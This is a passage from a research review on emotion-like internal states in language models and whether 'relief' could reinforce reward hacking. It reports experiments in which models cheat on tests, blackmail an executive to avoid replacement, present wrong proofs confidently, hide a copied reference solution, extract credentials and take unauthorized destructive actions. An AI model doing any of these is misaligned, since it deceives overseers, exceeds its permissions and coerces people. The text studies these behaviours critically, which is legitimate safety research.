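Secondary accounts describe an increase in the cheating rate from roughly 5% to 70%. The text of Anthropic's summary doesn't include these figures. The summary plots the cheating rate against steering strength, so the size of the increase depends on the strength used.

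When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, Claude's text included outbursts in capital letters, speculation about whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the tests passed. Adding the "desperate" vector raised cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical, with no emotional wording. This rules out one simple explanation, that steering makes the model write like a desperate person and it then cheats to stay consistent with its own words. It also means researchers can't reliably measure pressure by reading what a model writes.

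Anthropic found a similar effect in a test that involved no code. Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from the company's emails that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. The "desperate" reading spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails. Steering towards "desperate" increased blackmail, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

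Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate "anger" increased blackmail, but strong "anger" made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model became less hesitant. Some negative emotions seem to restrain a model, so "pressure" can't mean negative emotion in general.

Attempts to reproduce the work in other models have had mixed results. Hong (2026) repeated the first part of it on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Nine of 11 checks passed, but steering affected the model's behaviour differently than in the original work. *Gemotions*, an informal replication, repeated the blackmail test on Google's Gemma 4 31B. The model chose blackmail 86% of the time without steering, 89% with "desperate" added and 82% with "calm" added. Those changes are small but in the expected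 direction. The high starting rate limited how much "desperate" could increase blackmail, but it doesn't explain why "calm" reduced it by only four percentage points.

### Three kinds of failure in Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic described in April 2026, also shows high "desperate" and "frustrated" readings when it repeatedly fails. Anthropic's system card reports that high readings sometimes came before reward hacking. The card examines two long failures in detail and averages the readings over a group of shorter ones.

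One example is the failed proof mentioned earlier, of an algebraic inequality that was impossible to prove as stated. The model soon noticed that the problem left something out, but tried to prove it anyway. The "desperate" reading climbed steadily and stayed high while the model wrote "ugh", said several times that it was stuck, and claimed to give up but kept going. The reading fell when the model decided to set the free variables to zero and prove only that trivial case. The model went over this approach 56 times, and the reading spiked again when it had a moment of doubt. Towards the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model confidently presented a proof that was wrong.

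This is probably the closest published match to the idea that a shortcut brings relief. In the list-summing task, the "desperate" reading fell after the tests had passed, so the success itself could explain the fall. Here the reading fell when the model had only chosen a plan. The signal may therefore reflect the model's estimate of how well its plan will work, which a separate direction called the value axis tracks more directly. The shortcut is also useful to study because a competent grader would have given the proof no reward.

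But this is a single transcript, which Anthropic chose as an illustration. The published curve is a rolling average over 500 tokens, so it is hard to tell whether the reading fell just before or just after the model committed to the trivial case. The fall might have helped the model to settle if it came first, but otherwise it could only be a consequence. The transcript also doesn't show whether the model became more likely to choose trivial cases in later attempts.

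In the other long transcript, the model needed a tool for running commands to answer a simple question, but the tool was broken and returned nothing. "Frustrated" peaked early, during the first dozen or so silent failures. "Desperate" built up gradually and then fluctuated as the model made 847 attempts. The model tried to get information out through file names, open network ports and requests for web addresses, and it labelled one piece of code a "desperate hack". "Sorry" rose at the end, as the model drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

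The model was under pressure for a very long time, yet it ended by admitting failure. If it had been acting mainly for relief, it could have stopped hundreds of attempts earlier or made up an answer. Neither might have lowered the signal while the question remained unanswered, but in the proof, the model's decision to settle for much less than the task required was enough to lower it.

The shorter failures are what Anthropic calls answer thrashing. The model tries to write a certain word or number, writes a different one, notices the mistake and makes it again, often in increasingly angry language. Anthropic estimates that this happens in about 0.01% of training transcripts. It had previously attributed thrashing to wrongly labelled answers, but it also found thrashing on things like variable names, which suggests that memorized sequences can cause it too. The model usually recovers and completes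 the task, but it occasionally gives up and submits an empty answer.

Averaged over 40 examples, readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" spiked at the first mistake, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when the model recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse. So relief also follows honest recovery, and 40 examples support this, compared with one for relief after the trivial proof. If relief strengthened whatever behaviour came before it, it would strengthen correcting mistakes as well as taking shortcuts. It would favour shortcuts only if it came sooner, more often or in larger amounts after them than after honest work. Anthropic's published readings don't include this comparison.

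### Frustration during training

Most of these readings come from finished transcripts, but a hidden reward would have to act during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, tracked how often frustration and anxiety appeared in the model's reasoning over the later stages of training. Both were high at first and then declined. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had shown a similar decline. Its frustration mostly appeared as long, anxious uncertainty, while Mythos 5 was more prone to outbursts, often with swearing.

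A hidden reward for relief could produce this decline by teaching the model to end its struggles sooner, but so could several ordinary causes. The model fails less as it gets better at its tasks during training, and Anthropic says it tries to fix the training problems that cause such behaviour. Training may also teach the model to write about frustration less without changing its internal state. Anthropic got these figures by grading the written reasoning, and the Sonnet 4.5 results show that a model can be internally desperate while it writes calmly. The company says it is still uncertain of the root cause.

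Anthropic also ran probes, including some for emotions, on every transcript for most of the later training. It never used their scores as a direct training signal, so it did not deliberately reward relief. One probe, for "feeling bored", unexpectedly led the researchers to a reward hack. While working on a coding task, the model found the finished reference solution in the project's history. The task didn't forbid looking there. The model used the solution, justified its choices as good engineering and didn't mention the source in its final report. This looks more like taking an easy opportunity than a last resort after repeated failure.

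In other cases, the model stopped work early without explaining why. A tool that translates internal activity into short descriptions suggested that the model was tired or worried about running out of tokens. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent things, but the finding fits what was observed in Sonnet 4.5, whose "desperate" reading rose when it noticed how much of its token budget it had used. Stopping early is perhaps the simplest shortcut that could bring relief, and it doesn't depend on a flaw in the tests.

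### When negative emotion makes a model more careful

The strongest evidence against a simple link between pressure and bad behaviour also comes from Mythos Preview. Early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions the user hadn't authorized, such as deleting files or changing a live database in response to a question about it. Anthropic cut off real transcripts of these cases just before the destructive action and had the model continue each one many times, with and without steering.

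Steering the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering it toward frustration or paranoia made them less common. The difference seemed to come from how much the model stopped to think. Positive emotions reduced deliberation and negative ones increased it, and thinking made the risks more obvious to the model. In unsteered transcripts, too, readings for positive emotions were higher just before destructive actions than at similar moments when the model paused to think.

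Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected. It suspects that negative emotion makes the model ruminate, as it can with people, while positive emotion pushes the model to act immediately. That could also explain why steering Sonnet 4.5 away from "nervous" increased blackmail. In the list-summing task, however, the model has already failed, and more thinking may be how it finds the trick. Another possible explanation is that the experiments used different models and emotions, and frustration may not have the same effect as desperation. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same vectors in one model on both impossible tasks and destructive actions.

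Another Mythos Preview transcript suggests that failure can lead to extreme measures even when desperation isn't the main cause. The model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials, and it eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Internal features for persisting after failure and for changing approach were active as it worked. Another feature, which responds to phrases like "jackpot", grew stronger as the model made progress. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to accomplish the user's goal outweighed its sense of risk. If so, the prospect of success drew the model on, much like Berridge's rats, which worked to switch on the stimulation that made them eat.

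Anthropic also found that cheating at tasks was one of the behaviours that had increased most since the model's initial training on text. The researchers had trouble tying such changes to general internal mechanisms, but could sometimes trace them to training data that had directly reinforced very similar behaviour. In those cases, the ordinary training signal is enough to explain these behavioural changes.

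### Pressure from the prompt

Other researchers have put pressure on models through prompts. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small open model, four impossible coding tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list without looking through it. After its first answer, the model received one of eight follow-up messages, and Usman ran each message 20 times. A message saying that the system was down and every minute hurt users changed the model's internal activity the most relative to a calm message (41), but only 3 of the 20 final answers contained words associated with shortcuts. The message Usman labelled "pressure" changed internal activity the least (24), yet 11 of its 20 answers contained such words.

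The reason is probably that the "pressure" message permitted a narrow shortcut. Usman concludes that explicit permission triggers gaming more strongly than general stress does, so measuring pressure by how threatening a prompt sounds may be misleading.

The experiment provides less evidence about internal pressure states. Its internal measure was the distance between the model's average activity after a given message and after the calm one, so it would pick up any difference between the two. A friendly message inviting the model to explore why the task was impossible scored 35, more than a threat to cancel the project, and produced no shortcut words. Usman also took the reading at the end of the answer, when the model had already made its choice. The search for shortcut words included "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", which both appear in the "pressure" message, so a model could be counted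 as cheating just for repeating the prompt. A stricter measure counted only answers that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. By that measure, the "pressure" message produced three cases and the emergency message produced none.

Usman's steering had opposite effects in two sizes of Qwen. In the larger model, which is about two and a half times the size of the smaller one, adding the "pressure" direction raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 52% to 59%, and adding the "calm" direction lowered it to 45%. In the smaller model, "pressure" lowered the probability from 16% to 12%, and "calm" raised it to 27%. The test used only four questions, so neither result is firm.

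In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) studied models that act as agents, planning trips or using websites and software tools. They define "agentic pressure" as a property of the situation that grows as the acceptable options run out, and say it isn't an internal psychological state. In one example, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning under a strict rule against flights. It searched the trains, found that the fastest arrived five hours late, tried again and then booked a flight "as an exception". When the request contained no urgency, the agent kept to the rule and explained that it couldn't meet the deadline.

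Under high pressure, the share of safety rules that OpenAI's GPT-4o followed fell from 71% to 55%, while its success at reaching goals rose from 61% to 69%. The share that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed fell from 69% to 47%, but its success also fell. Jiang and Tang distinguish this from reward hacking because their agents had clear rules and broke them knowingly, but they counted an attempt as a success even if it broke a rule. If a company trained a model on a score like that, the task reward would directly strengthen the rule-breaking.

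They also tried to shield the agent's planning component from urgent messages and failing tools. Under pressure, Gemini's rule-following then fell by about 13 percentage points instead of 22, but GPT-4o's still fell by 15 instead of 17. Jiang and Tang take this as confirmation that the perception of pressure causes the violations. They may be right, but they didn't measure internal activity, and the shielding also hides information about the situation. An agent that weighs a rule against an urgent goal could behave the same way without any pressure state.

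### From causing shortcuts to reinforcing them

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 experiments tested for causation by changing the model's internal activity directly while keeping the task the same. They show that a pattern of activity that rises with failure can cause cheating, at least in that model and on those tasks. They don't show how much of the cheating that happens without intervention comes from this pattern, because researchers can push it to levels it might never reach naturally.

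Steering experiments are even weaker evidence about relief. When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview, it added the vector at every token, so the added part didn't fall when the model found a way out of the problem. If the Sonnet 4.5 experiments worked the same way, the model cheated more even though the added part of the pressure never fell. The model might still have cheated because it expected relief, but the simpler explanation is that high desperation makes cheating more likely, whether or not the signal falls afterwards.

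More fundamentally, steering doesn't change the model's weights. Once the researchers remove the vector, the model is the same as before, whether or not it cheated. Reinforcement means an experience changes what the model does later, so an experiment that doesn't change the weights can't test for reinforcement.

Pressure could still make a model learn shortcuts faster even if relief played no part, because training can only reinforce a trick that the model tries. Suppose Claude finds the list-summing trick in 1% of attempts when calm and 20% when desperate. In eight attempts, it would find the trick at least once about 8% of the time when calm and about 83% of the time when desperate. Since the tests reward the trick whenever it appears, the desperate model would learn it much sooner from the task reward alone. If researchers found that models learn shortcuts faster under pressure, they would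 have to rule out this explanation before attributing the effect to relief.

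## Internal estimates of success and how training changes them

The fall in Claude Mythos Preview's "desperate" reading during its failed proof may have reflected the model's estimate of whether its plan would work. Three studies from 2026 found such internal estimates in smaller open models.

### The value axis

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from that point on. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for an equivalent inside Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They found a direction in its activity that tracks whether the current approach seems likely to succeed, and called it the value axis.

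The researchers built the axis from 300 guessing games. In each game, a player rewrote paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and received only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns, so the researchers could decide when the player worked out the rule. From then on, the player satisfied it on the first try.

The measurement uses the first paragraph written after the player discovers the rule. Suppose the player knows that the rule requires a dash and writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Before the dash, the player hasn't met the rule, and after it, success is certain. The researchers ran the games through Qwen, took its average activity on the words after the dash and subtracted its average activity on the words before it. They averaged these differences over all the games to get the value axis.

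They then tested the axis on 25 new rules. It separated the words after the key moment from those before it with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the "after" words always come later in the paragraph, so position alone could explain some of that score. The tests on mathematics and code are more informative.

For the mathematics test, Qwen answered 455 questions from AIME, an American competition, and the researchers then asked it whether each answer was correct. Readings taken just before it replied were higher on questions where it tended to say yes. Readings were lower in attempts where the model reconsidered, which the researchers detected from phrases like "Wait" and "Actually", and they dropped sharply just before it changed course, as one would expect if a low estimate prompts the change.

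In the coding test, correct solutions got higher readings than damaged copies. The differences were clearest when the lines were shuffled or every variable name was shortened to a single letter. Short names make a program harder to read but don't stop it working. Real bugs, which left the code looking much the same, were harder to tell apart from correct code. So the axis seems to respond partly to whether code looks right, and a tidy reward hack might get a high reading.

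Steering showed that the axis also affects behaviour. Pushing Qwen's activity towards high value made it backtrack less, say more often that a half-finished solution would succeed, and write shorter code with fewer comments. Pushing it towards low value made it reconsider more and write long, rambling comments.

### Training a favourite word

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether training could change what the model assigns a high value to. They used direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They trained 50 versions of Qwen, each to pick one favourite word from any list that contained it. After training, the models picked their favourite word 88% of the time, up from 27%.

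The internal value of the favourite word rose too, although nothing in the training measured it. The favourite had the highest reading of all the listed words 21% of the time before training, which is close to chance, and 36.2% of the time afterwards. The rise appeared in 44 of the 50 models and carried over to ordinary sentences containing the word. Training a model to avoid a word had a smaller, opposite effect.

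The researchers then gave some of these models unrelated coding problems and asked them to use a certain word when naming things. When the word was their favourite, the models wrote shorter code and explained it less, much as they did when steered towards high value. Other words made little difference.

Code with less explanation isn't necessarily worse, but in one published example it was. The task is to work out when the last ant walks off a plank. The program that uses the favourite word, "vase", mixes up the ants walking left and right and gives wrong answers. The comparison program, which uses "candle", gets the directions right and explains them in a comment. We can't tell from one example whether such errors are typical.

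These results suggest that if training rewarded a particular hack often enough, using the hack might raise the model's estimate of success. The model might then check the rest of its work less. But the training in this experiment directly favoured the word, and the higher reading was a side effect. Nothing suggests that the higher reading made training favour the word more.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable an option is. When they took readings on the list in the user's message instead of on the model's own answer, training barely changed the readings. Steering an option towards high value within the user's message also didn't make the model pick it more often.

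A different direction, which the researchers call the boundary axis, did affect the choice. They built it by comparing the player's activity after its first +1 with its activity on the paragraph that earned the +1. When they steered an option along this axis, the model picked it 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. They interpret the axis as representing how good something is, or how likely it is to earn approval. Confidence and attraction can therefore be separate inside a model, so a rise in confidence could keep a model on a shortcut without making the model seek that rise.

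### An axis from a maze of emoji

Guessing games and favourite words come with associations from human text. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to isolate the effect of reward by training models in a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. The model chose one of four directions at each step. Reaching a triangular ruler earned a reward, landing on a card index a penalty, and receipts marked the ordinary path. David Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, gives the values as +20 for the ruler, −10 for the card index and −0.1 per step.

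After training, the researchers recorded the model's activity when its choice led to a ruler and subtracted its average activity for the other two outcomes. This gave a reward vector, and the same calculation for the card index gave a punishment vector. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions.

A standard measure of this is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The method itself produces some of the opposition, because three equally spaced averages would give a cosine of −0.5. The researchers therefore also compared the ruler and the card index each with the ordinary path alone. Equal spacing would then give +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

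In Africa's replication, the cosine for a larger Qwen model fell from +0.15 early in training to −0.86 later, close to the −0.85 that Africa reports for the original study. A smaller Qwen model reached only −0.54, which is weaker evidence given the effect of equal spacing. A Llama model that never mastered the maze stayed at +0.09. The opposition therefore seems to depend on the model learning the task, but this comparison covers only three models.

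Han and colleagues found that the vectors also affected models' behavior on tasks unrelated to the maze. Steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, backtrack excessively and refuse harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The punishment vector also aligned with the models' representations of negative emotions, which links it to the emotion vectors found in Claude. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the reward reading was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, even among answers the model gave with similar confidence.

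The researchers call this the functional welfare axis, a direction representing how well or badly things are going for the model's goals. To check that the effects weren't just about rulers, they swapped the rewarded and penalized emoji. The effects depended on the reward, not the emoji.

The vectors also worked in models that had never seen the maze. Adding the punishment vector from a maze-trained model to one of these models produced the same changes in mood, confidence, backtracking and refusal, even when the model had learned only to predict text. Han and colleagues conclude that maze training used an existing axis rather than creating one. Human writing often describes people succeeding and failing, so a model could plausibly learn such an axis from text alone.

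This result is relevant to the idea of hidden reward because an arbitrary number from a grader became linked to an internal signal with broad effects on behaviour. But the link runs from the reward to the signal, and a hidden reward would need the reverse. The effects also largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so linking a behaviour to the axis doesn't require reward.

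Han has remarked that the model didn't seem to "like" the rewarded ruler emoji outside the maze, though the team didn't test this rigorously. In the Qwen experiment, however, the favourite words kept their higher value in unrelated code. The difference may come from the training, since the Qwen models learned to pick a word from many different lists, while the others learned to find their way around a maze. It is therefore hard to predict whether a rewarded hack would keep its high internal value on new tasks.

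### How much models rely on the signal

Steering can change a model's behaviour through a signal that the model hardly uses otherwise. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this with another text maze. At one point in each run, an unavoidable wind carried the model to a tile worth either +15 or −15. In some runs, a message announced the outcome three steps ahead. The researchers found a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones, then tested both adding and removing it.

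In Qwen3-4B, adding a natural amount of this direction changed 3.8% of the model's actions, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1% each. But announcing a bad outcome changed about 41% of actions, and removing the direction barely affected the difference between the model's responses to good and bad news. The direction can therefore influence the model's actions, but the model's normal reaction to news mostly didn't depend on it, at least at the points in the network that the researchers tested.

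Training made the model rely on this direction more. Li and colleagues trained the same model with the maze settings that Han and colleagues had used, then repeated the tests. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference between the responses to good and bad news by 2% before training and 19% after. The direction also became much better at predicting how much reward the model would still receive. This was a single training run, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen the connection between a model's internal estimate of success and its behavior.

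The readings also depended on what the model had predicted. Two runs that ended on the same tile with the same score message could give different readings because only one had included an announcement. When the researchers edited a transcript to replace the announcement of a good outcome with one of a bad outcome, the later readings reversed. Swapping the sentence about where the model had landed had little effect. A fall in pressure after a shortcut could also depend on what came earlier in the attempt, so researchers can't assume that equal readings mean equal prospects.

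Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, looked for effects of the state without steering. They repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, which moved the model towards distress on a replicated version of the welfare axis. In a separate test, they gave the model up to seven rejections and then a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

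Higher "frustration" and "desperation" readings just before the opportunity to misbehave predicted misbehaviour, even after the researchers controlled for the number of rejections. Another AI model's ratings of how frustrated the writing looked did not predict it. But steering Gemma towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by four percentage points, about as much as steering it in a random direction. Jhaveri and colleagues consider this weak evidence against a causal role because they steered only slightly. Rejection is also evidence that honest attempts aren't working, which gives a model a reason to look at the answer key whatever its internal state.

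### Value and dopamine neurons

In a third study, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched individual parts of a language model for the two main quantities of reinforcement learning theory. These are value, which is the expected reward, and prediction error, which is the amount that expected reward changes from one step to the next. The paper calls the parts that track them "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", terms borrowed from neuroscience. A neuron in the model is one number in the list that makes up its activity at a given layer. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons in the brain signal prediction error.

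To find the value neurons, the researchers trained a small separate network to predict from the model's activity whether the model would answer correctly. They trained it to keep its predictions consistent from one token to the next and to match the actual result at the end. They then discarded the inputs that least affected its predictions. Less than 1% of the neurons were enough to preserve its accuracy.

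Predictions made before the model had written anything were only moderately good, averaging 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictions from question length alone scored 0.62, so some of what the value neurons carry at that stage may be simple clues about difficulty. Predictions made at the end of the answer mostly scored above 0.8.

Switching off the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer cut a Qwen model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four such tests. Its recall of facts was largely unaffected, and switching off random neurons barely changed its mathematics score. Xu and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity for other reasons. The damage to reasoning also doesn't prove that the model was using those neurons to estimate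 its chances of success.

For the dopamine neurons, they divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each one. If the model reaches the right result in 2 of 10 continuations from one point and in 7 of 10 from the end of the next paragraph, its expected reward has risen from 0.2 to 0.7, so without discounting, the prediction error for that paragraph is +0.5. They kept only paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction, and again found that a small share of neurons could predict the error. In one example, a neuron's activation peaked when the model found a crucial step, and in another it dipped when the model made a logical mistake.

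A jump in expected success looks a lot like relief, since it could be the same event as a fall in pressure. But the peaks that Xu and colleagues describe came with real progress on mathematics problems. It is unknown whether the neurons would also peak when a model found a way to fool the grader.

### Why an estimate of reward is not a reward

A model's internal estimate of success helps produce its next token, but the basic training calculation includes neither that estimate nor relief. If Claude finds a trick in the list-summing task and the grader catches it, training makes the trick less likely, however high the estimate rose when Claude found it.

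In an animal, the dopamine signal itself appears to cause learning, but a language model's dopamine neurons don't change its weights, so the word "dopamine" can be misleading. Some training methods do compute the advantage using a learned estimate of value, called a critic, but engineers have to build that connection.

Even a deliberate connection would add nothing if the estimates were accurate. Write V₀ for the estimate at the start of an attempt, V₁ for the estimate after one paragraph, and so on, with the grader's score r replacing the last estimate. Without discounting, the prediction errors add up to

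(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (r − V_last) = r − V₀

where V_last is the final estimate before the score arrives. Every estimate except the first cancels out. If two of eight attempts at the list-summing task pass, an accurate starting estimate is 0.25. The errors then add up to +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure, which are exactly the advantages that ordinary training would give.

Suppose the model's estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.9 when it finds the trick, and the grader then gives zero. The rise contributes +0.65 and the drop to zero contributes −0.9, for a total of −0.25. The total would be positive only if training rewarded the rise and left out the drop. That could happen if engineers rewarded the model's last internal estimate without comparing it with the grader's score.

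### Relief as a guide within one attempt

An internal estimate of success can still make a model more likely to stick with a shortcut without being a reward. Failure lowers the estimate, and the model starts to look for alternatives. If it finds a shortcut that looks promising, the estimate rises, and the model becomes less likely to check its work or change its approach. Relief could guide choices within a single attempt in this way, which is the fourth meaning of hidden reward.

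The steering experiments on Qwen3-8B support two parts of this process, since a low estimate made the model reconsider and a high one made it persist. Anthropic's results on destructive actions also fit, because positive emotions made Claude Mythos Preview deliberate less before it acted. The studies don't show that starting a shortcut raises the estimate. The failed proof suggests it might, but that case involved the "desperate" reading instead of the value axis. None of the three studies tested the process on reward hacks, so the whole account is an inference.

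*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* raises a related concern about attempts to make models less distressed by failure. If training made a model's activity during failing attempts resemble its activity during successful ones, the model might become less able to detect that it was failing. A shortcut that raised its internal estimate of success too far could temporarily have the same effect.

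Even a modest effect could matter over a long attempt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has adopted a shortcut and has ten later opportunities to reconsider. If it has a 10% chance of abandoning the shortcut at each one, it will still be using it at the end of about 35% of attempts. If a higher estimate of success cuts that chance to 5%, the figure rises to about 60%. In this way, relief could make shortcuts much more common before any training takes place.

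The same process would help honest work, so it favours shortcuts only if they raise the estimate more than they should. This seems possible, because an arbitrary favourite word could raise the estimate and harmless changes to variable names could lower it. But a model that recognises a shortcut as a trick might represent it as a failure to do what the user asked. Its estimate would then stay low, making it more likely to keep looking for a solution. The outcome probably depends on whether the model represents its goal as passing the tests or as solving the problem.

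Researchers have started to track internal signals while models learn to hack. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes tracking the concepts of shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated throughout such training. None of the three indicates whether the model expects its approach to work. Jhaveri and colleagues took their readings just before Gemma could open the answer key, so they can't show whether opening it brought the model any relief.

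## Whether models act to end bad states

Escaping a bad state doesn't prove that a model was seeking relief. People who leave a burning building become less afraid, but they leave because of the fire. A good test offers real relief in some cases and fake relief in others, then checks whether the model behaves differently. Most experiments on how models respond to bad states don't include this test, so each result may have a simpler explanation.

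### Leaving unpleasant conversations

*AI Wellbeing*, a study of 56 models by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures "functional wellbeing", meaning behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. The researchers had models choose between pairs of experiences, such as helping a user with a medical school letter or helping a user fabricate an insurance claim, and used the choices to calculate a score for each experience.

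Choices between pairs give only a ranking. Adding 5 to every score would leave every choice the same, so the lowest-ranked experience might be bad or just less good than the others. *AI Wellbeing* therefore also looks for a zero point, a threshold below which a model consistently treats experiences as bad. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it puts coding at +0.70, tedious tasks at −0.33 and conversations with a user in crisis at −1.34. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, score lowest at −1.63.

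The researchers also gave models a tool for ending the conversation. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, models used it significantly more often in very negative conversations, and the pattern was stronger in larger models. The conversations they ended typically involved threats, insults or jailbreaks.

The scores therefore predict model behavior, but that behavior may have other causes. Companies train models to refuse jailbreaks, and ending the conversation is a way of refusing. People in novels and on internet forums walk away from abuse, so a model imitating human text might do the same. Having a tool for ending conversations also suggests to the model that some of them ought to end. Tedious work would be a better test, because it scores below zero but a helpful assistant should still finish it. Ending a conversation also ends the model's activity in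 it, so there is no later measurement that could show relief.

Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that Richard Ren, one of the researchers, accepts that training may have taught models to behave as if they had wellbeing. In the same article, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, says it is unclear whether a model is expressing its own feelings or playing a character by representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

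### Coming back to the same pictures

The study also tested how strongly models can prefer something, using optimised inputs that the researchers called "euphorics". To make a euphoric image, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to make the model prefer the image more. For Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an open model that accepts images, the preference score started near −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5. People see only coloured static in these images, but models describe kittens, pandas and smiling families.

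In one experiment, a model repeatedly chose among four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant natural images, one to unpleasant natural images, and one to images optimised to be as unwelcome as possible. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

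This is better evidence than the stop button, because the options' labels meant nothing, so the models had to learn from what each option delivered. However, the researchers had optimised the images so that models would choose them. The models may have kept choosing them only because that optimisation carried over to a new kind of choice, regardless of what the images did to the models' internal state.

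The images also affected measures the researchers hadn't optimised them for. Models' ratings of their own state rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more positive. The Center for AI Safety takes this as evidence that the measures reflect something in common. That may be right, but a model that detects kittens in an image would probably write more cheerfully even if they didn't. The experiment also concerns seeking something pleasant, whereas relief means ending something unpleasant, and a model could do one without the other.

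The researchers also used reinforcement learning to write "text euphorics", descriptions that models preferred in hypothetical comparisons. One describes warm sunlight, fresh bread and good friends. In contrived settings, models chose such a text over saving a human life. The experimenter's framing matters a great deal here, because no one dies as a result of a hypothetical choice and the model doesn't get what the text describes.

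Gioino reports that models exposed to euphorics were also more willing, if promised more of them, to comply with requests they would normally refuse. The effect was small. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* describes a test in which researchers presented euphoric images as a reward, unpleasant ones as a threat and neutral ones for comparison. Compliance with unsafe requests was highest with the reward, but the differences were usually no more than 10 percentage points and mostly below 5.

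Compliance was lowest with the threat. If the threat was to show the unpleasant image after a refusal, a model acting to avoid bad states should have complied more than it did with the neutral image. The result makes more sense if the images changed the model's general tone or caution.

### Frustration after repeated rejection

The pressure in the list-summing task came from failure, so experiments in which models repeatedly fail are more relevant than those with pleasant pictures. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders documented Gemma 3's frustration when its answers were repeatedly rejected in *Gemma Needs Help* (2026). Jhaveri and colleagues report that the model also did worse on tasks where it showed this distress. The distress could have caused the worse performance, but doing worse isn't an attempt to end the distress. The model could also have done worse because it had to try less promising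 answers after its best one was rejected.

Jhaveri and colleagues measured the effect of rejection in four kinds of conversation, each paired with a similar but uneventful one. Another AI model rated how frustrated Gemma's last reply sounded, from 0 to 10. Seven rejections on impossible puzzles raised the rating from 3.08 to 5.83. Four rejections of answers to ordinary requests raised it more, from 0.33 to 4.58. A conversation with a distressed user who didn't reject anything raised it by only 0.58.

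When the user then asked an unrelated question about a refrigerator, the frustration rating fell almost to zero. Because the user changed the subject, the fall doesn't show that Gemma would have done anything to bring it about, even though it looks like relief.

Gemma broke more rules after seven rejections, and opening the forbidden answer key accounted for almost all of the increase. It could also have falsely claimed success, agreed with a false statement or quit. Quitting would have been the most direct way out, yet it contributed little or nothing to the increase. In one case, Gemma said it opened the key because it had "exhausted all logical approaches", which is a reason for needing the answers. A correct answer might also have ended the rejections, so the test can't rule out relief as a motive, but Gemma's choices look more like attempts to complete the task than to escape it.

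An informal experiment described on an online forum offers apparent evidence that models act to end bad states. The experimenter gave chatbots 20 very hard puzzles, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or skipped one. When the chatbots were allowed to skip up to ten puzzles, most skipped two or three. A version of Llama that had received only its initial training on text skipped none. The experimenter proposed that later training makes models feel something like tension about being wrong, and that they skip puzzles to reduce it.

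Skipping can only lower the expected score, but not by much. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of three puzzles would lose 0.03 expected points by skipping them. The word "lifeline" implies that a contestant should use it, and the chatbots used different numbers of lifelines depending on how many the experimenter offered, so they may have been responding to the framing. Developers also train chatbots to follow instructions and admit uncertainty, which would explain why the untrained Llama behaved differently. The experimenter didn't measure any internal state, so the tension is a guess about why the models skipped.

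### Whether the measures track anything

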